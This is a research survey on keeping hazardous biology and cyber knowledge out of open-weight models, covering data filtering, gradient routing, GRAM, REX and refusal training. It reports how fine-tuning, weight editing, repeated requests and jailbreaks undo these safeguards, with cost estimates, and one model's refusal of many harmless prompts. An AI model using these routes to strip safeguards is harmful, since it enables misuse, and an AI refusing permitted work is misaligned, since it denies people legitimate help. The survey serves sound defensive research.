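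Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the field closest to it. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and compared two ways of treating medical tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. In removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

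The researchers could not label every token by hand, so they used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. They picked out about 600 features related to medicine and labelled the tokens that strongly activated them. They then trained a small classifier on these labels to label the whole dataset. The classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security.

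For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did, so it had higher precision at the same recall. The largest models trained on filtered tokens scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, rated their free-form answers to ordinary health questions about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's answers.

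Rathi and Radford's main result is a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000-fold for token removal, against about 30-fold for document filtering, both at 1.8 billion weights. They measured each filtered model's loss on medical text, a score for how badly it predicts each next token, and compared the computation used to train it with what an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. An unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the training computation to match the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering.

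The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because developers want to filter data for much larger models. The exact figure deserves some caution, because the models in the study span roughly two orders of magnitude in training computation and a factor of 7,000 is nearly four. Rathi and Radford therefore probably estimated the matching unfiltered model by extending a trend line instead of training one. They also warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

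The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how weak the model is at medicine at release, not how hard the filter is to undo. An attacker cares about how fast the model can learn medicine, which Rathi and Radford measured separately by fine-tuning their models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing token removal took about 13 times as much text as undoing an unlearning method. Loss masking took three times as much text as unlearning, and document filtering only one and a half times as much.

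In their work on labelling errors, they flipped some of the labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove text aggressively. It then caught nearly all the medical text along with a good deal of harmless text, but a large enough model could learn the harmless subjects from what was left. Performance was somewhat worse across the board.

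### Protein and genome models

Some of the most direct evidence on undoing a filter comes from models trained on biological sequences rather than text. A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and can then estimate whether a mutation will help or harm a protein's function. A genome model does something similar with DNA. Scientists use both for medical research, and developers usually publish the weights. Some developers leave viruses out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

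Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of the same design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36% of that gain, but 99% of the unfiltered models' gain on other proteins.

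The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences cost the most. It took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations), or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which comes to $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The restored model was slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

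The compute needed to undo the filtering rose with model size. A model with 650 million weights needed less than 5 exaFLOPs to recover the same ability. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute needed could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact trend is uncertain.

An earlier study found a similar weakness in Evo 2, a published genome model whose developers had excluded the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version on viral sequences. After less than one hour on an H100, the model predicted sequences from a virus species it had not seen as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training, if the fine-tuning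 data included close relatives of that species. More distant relatives helped much less, and in one case a longer run produced no significant improvement.

Predicting the effects of mutations took 28.9 hours on an H100, or about $116 at the same price. The correlation between Evo 2's predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained without a filter. Some of the relevant information was apparently present from the start, because Wei and colleagues could extract useful predictions from Evo 2's internal activations without changing its weights.

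So a model trained on filtered data can still have much of what it needs to learn an excluded subject, because it has learned related subjects that work in similar ways. But both studies also suggest that a model needs data on the particular viruses, or on close relatives, to perform well on them. Maiwald and colleagues therefore see some promise in controlling access to the most dangerous sequence data, though most of the relevant data is now public.

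None of these scores measures the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how a given improvement in predicting viral proteins affects biological risk.

### The price of undoing Deep Ignorance

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to undo the filter in Deep Ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the time for all four runs together:

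- Two chips for 17 hours is 34 chip-hours.
- Divided by four, that is 8.5 chip-hours per run. They round this up to about 10 for a run that retrains all of the model's weights.
- At $5 per chip-hour, one run costs about $50.

A second calculation supports the figure. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs. At the speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume for their protein models, this would take around ten hours.

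They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues carried out cost $50, but the filtered models were still below the unfiltered one when it ended. Full recovery would cost more, by an unknown amount, though this probably would not change the conclusion very much. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not a large amount of fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money.

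The cost of computation is therefore a weak barrier, at least for models of this size. A model a hundred times larger would need about a hundred times as many operations for the same number of tokens, which would raise the cost to around $5,000. That would deter a casual user but not an organised group.

Data is more likely to be the obstacle for an attacker. The $50 attack used a ready-made collection of papers that experts had chosen. O'Brien and colleagues say its makers spent more than $200,000 on the collection and its companion tests, which cover biology and several other subjects. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. They published their models and code but not the documents that the filter removed.

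This barrier varies by subject. It is low for proteins because their sequences are in public databases. The practical knowledge needed to make a weapon may be hard to get, since much of it is scattered, badly documented or secret. Nobody has measured how good a hazardous dataset must be for fine-tuning on it to work, and O'Brien and colleagues leave that question to future research.

Lack of skill is the other barrier. Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors cannot fine-tune a language model. Gathering the right data may take even more expertise, since someone who doesn't know the subject will struggle to tell good sources from bad ones. But someone who can choose good sources may not need much help from the model.

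The need for data and skill doesn't protect against derivatives, since people can download a retrained model without having either. Filtering works best when the people who could undo it don't want to share the resulting models. EleutherAI also claims only limited protection for its models, which it calls tamper-resistant but not tamper-robust. It hopes this resistance is enough against people who have little data.

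### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering gives the model no training signal about the missing subject, and the model can still learn some of it from the text that remains. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used the removed documents in training. It trained models on filtered data in the normal way, but after every 50 steps it added one step on the most medical of the removed documents. This step made the correct next token less probable, instead of more probable as in ordinary training.

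They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on similar text. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
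| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER took about 20 times as much text to undo as document filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, starting from a factor of three, while unlearning after training gained almost nothing. DETER did little damage to general abilities. It reduced biology ability more, but at the largest size it did so less than token filtering or unlearning.

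Even after a twentyfold increase, the amount of fine-tuning needed is small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the number used to pretrain the largest model. By the same arithmetic as before, fine-tuning on that many tokens would take less than a minute on one H100 and cost a few cents.

Filtered models in Deep Ignorance were still behind after 300 million tokens, and much of the difference from these figures is probably due to how each study measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can make much of that progress by picking up vocabulary and style. In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions. The model trained with DETER was still behind the filtered one after about eight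 times as much fine-tuning as it had needed to match the unfiltered model's loss, although by then it did no worse than the model with token filtering.

The method depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it. If it wrongly flags a harmless one, the model may lose that document and also train against it. The results so far cover one harmless subject and models much smaller than those people use. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining DETER with token filtering, which nobody has yet tested. Other researchers have instead tried pretraining models so that the dangerous knowledge is confined to a part the developer can delete.

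### Must a model know a hazard in order to refuse it?

One objection to filtering is that a model trained without hateful text may not recognise a hateful request, and so may comply with it.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that deleting harmful text also throws away valuable information, so they rewrote much of it instead. For example, they turned a web page with a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why they were wrong. They also turned harmful text into dialogues that demonstrate refusal, and tagged unsafe passages so that the model could learn to avoid them. Together with some filtering, these methods cut the rate of successful attacks on a model with 1.7 billion weights from 38.8% to 8.4%. O'Brien and colleagues report that in this study and another, models trained on data filtered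 for toxic content were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a propensity differs from a body of knowledge. A model can learn to insult people from ordinary language, without any special information, but it cannot easily work out the details of a laboratory method unless it was trained on the few documents that contain them. Filtering should therefore work for technical knowledge and fail for toxicity, which fits most of the results so far. Casper and colleagues draw a similar line, but add that filtering for very narrow scientific topics has also failed. They leave open what filtering can do about hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

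Rathi and Radford tested the objection by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. They think the task is easy for such a model because it only has to detect words that rarely appeared in its training data.

This answers the objection for one kind of filter. The model trained with document filtering, the method Deep Ignorance used, learned the rule badly and refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily teach them to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease.

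The objection matters less for open-weight models than it might seem, because once someone has removed the refusals, the model's lack of knowledge is the only one of the two safeguards left. Refusals still matter for ordinary users, because a clear refusal serves them better than a confident but false answer about a pathogen.

### Can censors use the same tools?

The same data filtering that removes virology from a model's training data could also remove a massacre in a country's history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship, including data filtering. They consider filtering the most expensive of these tools to misuse but also the most thorough, because a model cannot repeat information it never had unless someone supplies it later.

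Their main example is China, where, according to a 2024 *Financial Times* report, AI companies begin by filtering "problematic" information out of their training data and compiling lists of sensitive keywords, much like the blocklist in Deep Ignorance. Censorship can also spread unintentionally to Western models, which researchers have found give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the available text in that script has already passed through state censorship.

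The cost of pretraining offers some protection because few people can afford it, but the governments and big technology companies that Ball and Hackemann worry about can. A stronger reply to their concern is that censors do not need safety research, since keyword lists have long existed and a government can ban the models it dislikes, as China has done. Better classifiers would still help a censor by making it possible to remove a viewpoint and not just a name.

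Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, and they call for outside audits, better tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that no single developer decides what people can learn.

Open weights help with the last of these, and here it is an advantage that a filter is easy to undo. A user who finds that a downloaded model lacks information about a historical event can put an account of it in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on a few books. Reliable accounts of most suppressed events are easy to find outside the country that suppresses them, while instructions for making a weapon are not, so having to find the missing data should hinder a dissident less than a terrorist. Methods like DETER would narrow that difference if they make every kind of missing knowledge harder to restore.

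Outsiders can judge a filter more easily if they know what it removed. EleutherAI released its filtering code along with models trained with and without the filter, so anyone can compare them. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content but none says precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

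## Can a dangerous capability be confined to a removable part of the model?

Researchers can train a language model so that much of what it learns about a subject such as virology ends up in a small group of weights, which the developer can delete before publication. In models trained this way from the start, deletion works about as well as filtering the training data. That result comes from models with at most five billion weights. Deletion works less well when a model has already learned the subject through ordinary training.

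The main advantage of a removable part over filtering is that it lowers the cost of producing models both with and without the hazardous knowledge. Filtering produces only the model without it, so a developer who also wants a version with it, for example to offer to a vetted biosecurity laboratory, must pay for a second pretraining run. With a removable part, one run produces both versions. The developer keeps the whole model for vetted users and publishes a copy with the part deleted. People who download the public version can't simply switch the capability back on, because the file doesn't contain the deleted weights.

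### How gradient routing works

Ordinary training adjusts each weight based on its gradient, which measures how a small change to that weight would affect the model's error. The algorithm calculates gradients for all the weights whatever the text is about, so a virology paper changes the same weights as a recipe.

In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the developer reserves some weights for the hazardous subject before training starts. When the model trains on text about that subject, the algorithm blocks or reduces the gradients for certain other weights, so training mainly changes the reserved weights. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

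Developers must label hazardous text in order to route it, and they could use the same labels to filter it out instead. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing has an advantage over filtering because it also captures some of the text that the labels miss, an effect they call absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. This is probably because, once some weights specialise in a subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those same weights, whether or not it is labelled.

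### Selective gradient masking

A later version, selective gradient masking, handles three kinds of text differently. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used these rules:

- For text labelled hazardous, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- For text labelled harmless, the reserved weights are off and the other weights change. This teaches the model to manage without the part that the developer will delete.
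- For text with an uncertain label, the whole model makes the prediction and all the weights can change.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology could be removed. They compared this masked model with two filtered models, one trained without the biology articles and the other without the medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

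They then fine-tuned the models on biology text until each matched an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens for the masked model, 85 million and 92 million for the two filtered models, and only 13 million for a model treated with an unlearning method called RMU. Confining the knowledge was therefore about as durable as filtering it out. Both were still easy to undo, since training a model this small on 92 million tokens takes only minutes on one H100 chip.

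Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of labelling errors by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved about 3% of the main weights in each layer for Spanish and deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. The filtered model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few missed stories. The masked model's Spanish improved more slowly as the number of missed stories rose, but its English was somewhat worse. Less Spanish leaked into the general weights in larger models, though the largest model in that comparison had only 64 million weights.

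### GRAM

The largest test of models trained this way from scratch is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. In their main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the block of general weights beside it.

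The virology module always learns from virology text. In the main experiment, the general weights also learned from it, but only about half the time. Freezing the general weights during all training on virology text isolates the subject better but makes the model less capable, because technical papers also contain knowledge that is useful elsewhere. When the model trains on general text, the algorithm sometimes turns on a random module, so that the model works well whichever modules the developer later keeps.

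Roland and colleagues report their results as a "compute ratio". A score of 1 means a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. With a good method, the model should score near 1 on the subjects it keeps and much lower on those removed.

They first trained small models on children's stories and removed topics such as alien encounters. The last column of the table gives the scores after they fine-tuned the models on a small sample of the removed topics.

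| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores were within 0.02 of filtering's in every column. The scores for removed topics look high partly because predicting a story about aliens mostly means predicting ordinary English. Unlearning did worst, and a little fine-tuning reversed nearly all of it.

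In the more realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Filtering took five times as much computation because it needed a separate model for each of the five combinations of subjects.

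Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. This is encouraging, but they note in a blog post that larger models are still better at those subjects in absolute terms. They also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

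The fine-tuning test was mild. It used about half a million tokens per subject, while the attack on the filtered models in Deep Ignorance used about 300 million, or 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited adversary, and they expect that substantially more data or computation would partly restore the capability. They also used the same sample size for every model. Half a million tokens is a much smaller fraction of a large model's training than of a small one's, so one would expect the test's design to account for some of the apparent gain in resistance with model size.

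### A simpler alternative

Roland and colleagues also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original model stays frozen. The developer pretrains the model on filtered data, then trains an adapter on the hazardous subject. The public gets only the filtered model, while vetted users also get the adapter. In the 800-million-weight experiment, adapters worked about as well as GRAM for the same total computation.

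GRAM's modules could all be on at once without interfering with each other, whereas adapters generally got worse when combined. Four modules therefore gave 16 possible versions of the model. This matters more to a company with many kinds of customer than to a developer who needs only one public version and one full version.

The other test is more relevant to publishing weights. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, and the filtered model and the adapter method treated all the unlabelled text as general. Both scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM scored 0.60 on those subjects and did only slightly worse than the other two on general text. GRAM may therefore remove more than filtering does when a developer's labels are poor.

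However, Roland and colleagues chose the unlabelled half without regard to its content. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in an unusual language or with indirect wording. If it misses nearly all the documents of one kind, the module may never learn to absorb them. The researchers list such errors as a question for future research.

### Moving knowledge that a model already has

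Gradient masking and GRAM have to start at the beginning of pretraining, so developers can't use them on a finished model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge within models that had already learned it. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many separate blocks of weights called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts to process each token, so the model uses only a fraction of its weights at a time.

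Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory first identified the experts that hazardous text activated more than general text did. They copied eight of these in each layer to make new, removable experts, and weakened the originals. They then trained the model on both kinds of text, blocking hazardous text from updating the original experts and general text from reaching the new ones. During this training, the router learned to send hazardous text to the new experts. Finally, they deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

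They tested three open-weight models, including Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion weights. Its score on WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 32.4% (random guessing scores 25%). The combination worked better than either step alone. Deleting the experts lowered the score only to 62.9% before the round of unlearning, and unlearning without the new experts lowered it to 41.6%.

In the paper's headline result, Qwen3.5 scored only 42.8% on WMDP-Bio after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material. But they restored the hazardous experts for that training and deleted them again afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the model cannot, because they have only the stripped version. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for further training with and without the hazardous experts restored, and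 for models that had only the unlearning step.

| Model | Original | Stripped | Trained whole, then stripped | Stripped, then trained | Unlearning only, then trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 71.5% |

The fifth column is the most relevant to what happens after release. Ordinary fine-tuning restored about half or more of the lost score in all three models, without being intended to. REX still held up better than unlearning alone. In Deep Ignorance, fine-tuning on harmless text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, which suggests that REX leaves behind much knowledge that a filtered model never has. Jin and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on hazardous text, which would probably restore more.

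Cybersecurity scores started lower and recovered less. Qwen3.5 fell from 57.6% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity test after the removable part was taken out, and fine-tuning then raised its score to 35.9%.

### What stands in the way of using it

The most basic problem is that dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Removing hazardous biological knowledge from Qwen3.5 cut its score on the biology and health subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 86.9% to 66.9%. The other two models lost about as much. Scores in all other subjects fell by less than three points, so the loss was mostly on questions that a doctor or biology student might ask. Removing cybersecurity knowledge caused a similar loss in computer science.

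Some of this loss may come from the particular method, but Roland and colleagues think some subjects may be too closely connected for any method to separate cleanly. In that case filtering would fail too. They measured only how well their models predict text, which may not show whether a model can help someone complete a dangerous task.

The removable part also creates a security problem. When Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back into the stripped Qwen3.5, its WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% without any further training. Anyone who stole those experts could do the same with the public model. The developer and any vetted user who received the full weights would have to protect the experts as carefully as they would a closed model.

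Leading models have far more than five billion weights and go through extensive post-training. Nobody yet knows whether the hazardous knowledge in a GRAM model would stay in its module or spread to the general weights if the model were taught to follow instructions. Roland and colleagues add that the method would considerably complicate a developer's training process.

In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic cited this research as a possible way to make them safer. But it has not used GRAM in any of its models, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says it may never do so. REX could reach public use sooner because it doesn't require a new pretraining run, but it can only protect a model that the developer has not yet published. The original versions of Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 are already public, so anyone who wants the hazardous knowledge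 can download those instead.

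## What does refusal training do, and does it survive release?

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests that it has the knowledge to answer. A downloaded model still refuses if users run it unchanged, but they can easily remove the refusals, which leaves the knowledge intact. Refusal training takes much less effort than filtering or removable modules, because a developer can add it to a finished model in a few hours or days.

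### How developers teach refusal

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests and pairs each dangerous one with a refusal and each harmless one with a proper answer. The model learns to predict these responses token by token, as in pretraining. The harmless examples are essential because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse almost everything.

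Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes an effort to make NVIDIA's open Nemotron models refuse more reliably. Scale AI, which sells training data, first fine-tuned one of the models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts that its red team (people who attack models to find weaknesses) put together.

Supervised examples show a model what to say but not what to avoid. Preference training adds the bad response, so that the model learns from the contrast. Scale AI used a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to reduce this loss for each pair of responses:

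L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

- x is the request, y⁺ is the response the developer prefers, and y⁻ is the one the developer rejects.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to request x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage.
- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference.
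- σ is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the prompt x is a request for help making a nerve agent, y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ is a set of instructions. The reference model gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the instructions 40%. These numbers are simplified, since real responses are long and each has a tiny probability. At the start, the model in training is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69.

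After some training, the probability of the refusal is 60% and that of the instructions is 10%. The ratios are now 3 and 0.25, and their logarithms differ by about 2.5. With β at 0.1, σ(0.25) is about 0.56 and the loss has fallen to 0.58. With a larger β, the same change would have reduced the loss more, leaving less loss to remove by moving the model further from the reference.

Developers can also train refusals with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Scale AI used this method to teach Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to decline requests to profile people, such as flagging which job applicants are probably foreign-born. Bolt declined 8% of these requests before training and 59% afterwards, and it still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks. The training also carried over to two areas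 that its data did not cover, where Bolt declined 54% of profiling requests. The computing power cost about $186.

### Why the knowledge stays

The DPO loss depends only on how probable the two responses are. Training can reduce the loss by making the model more likely to open with "I can't help with that", after which the rest of a refusal follows naturally. The loss does not reward the model for forgetting chemistry. In the example, the model still gives the instructions a probability of 10%, so it must still have the knowledge needed to write them.

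Developers want the model to keep its knowledge of chemistry, because students and doctors need the same facts that could be misused. Lightning's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, did not drop after Scale AI's training.

### How open models differ as released

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. The safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on similar harmless ones. It gives refusals more weight because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

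Scale AI's benchmark, *FORTRESS* (2025), also combines 500 dangerous prompts about national security and public safety, often disguised, with 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. Another language model grades each response to a dangerous prompt using a checklist specific to that prompt. Lower scores are better on both sets of prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning alone cut Lightning's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Later training stages cut the score further, to 15.3, but the share of harmless requests that Lightning refused rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Since Scale AI supplied both the training and the test, an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence.

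Those figures are for Lightning with "thinking" on, meaning it writes out its reasoning before answering. With thinking off, its risk score was 38.1 even after the extra training, worse than the untreated model's score with thinking on. A business that turns thinking off to save money may therefore get a less safe model without changing the weights.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares several open models on FORTRESS. It appears to reverse FORTRESS's scale, so that higher scores are better in every column of the table below. The last column is for StrongREJECT, an older test that concentrates on ordinary crime.

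| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, dangerous prompts | FORTRESS, harmless prompts | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Public | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Public | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Public | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Public | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Public | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
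| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

All nine models score at least 98% on StrongREJECT, so that test no longer separates them, but FORTRESS does. On FORTRESS, DeepSeek V4 Pro safely handles fewer than half as many dangerous prompts as Inkling, and DeepSeek's R1 had the worst risk score in the benchmark's original 2025 comparison. Four of the open models did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, although one of them, Kimi K2.6, was ahead by less than half a point. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not mean that it will refuse poorly.

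Some cautious models also fail to answer harmless prompts. Claude Fable 5 has the best score on dangerous prompts but apparently failed to answer almost half of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol does well on both kinds of prompt, as does Inkling among the open models, although Inkling's scores come from its own developer.

How a request is worded can matter more than which model receives it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose but involved building a working exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

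This helps explain a harsher result from the nonprofit SaferAI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays a TechCrunch report that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to CAISI's exploit tasks than to its openly malicious requests. It is therefore too broad to say that GLM-5.2 refuses nothing, but that may be accurate for technical work that a skilled attacker would request without explaining why.

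On sensitive biology questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The comparison with American models reflects filters as well as refusal training, because CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, and ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers with no added filters. This is a fair way to compare what users would encounter, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

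Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, tested the next version, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Even a model that usually refuses may give little protection against someone who keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* recorded the share of red-teamers' attempts that broke each of 24 models' safeguards in a November 2026 contest. That share ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 3% chance of breaking Terra's safeguards at least once and a 70%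 chance of breaking Nemotron's.

Repeating a refused request does work, although real attempts are not independent of one another. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by repeating those tasks a few times. The provider of a closed model could notice the repeated requests, but nobody monitors requests to a downloaded model.

### The safety gap

All these tests measure models as their developers published them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after removing their refusals. It defines the safety gap as the resulting difference in "effective dangerous capability", a model's ability to give accurate, usable help with a harmful request.

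Measuring this directly would take a set of real weapons questions with expert answers, which would be dangerous to publish. The researchers, at the nonprofit FAR.AI, multiplied two simpler measures instead:

- *Compliance* is the share of harmful, open-ended questions that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers had a language model write 1,111 such questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.
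- *Accuracy* is the model's score on WMDP, the multiple-choice test whose biology questions Deep Ignorance also used. The researchers took whichever option the model considered most probable as its answer, so a refusal could not hide what it knew.

They tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the refusals both by fine-tuning and by editing the weights directly, which needs no training. They could not edit the largest Llama directly with their software and hardware, so its results come from fine-tuning alone.

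The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biological weapons questions, though the 70-billion-parameter model complied much more often. The modified models complied with up to 95%. Modification barely changed their accuracy, which is the clearest evidence that refusal training had left the knowledge in place.

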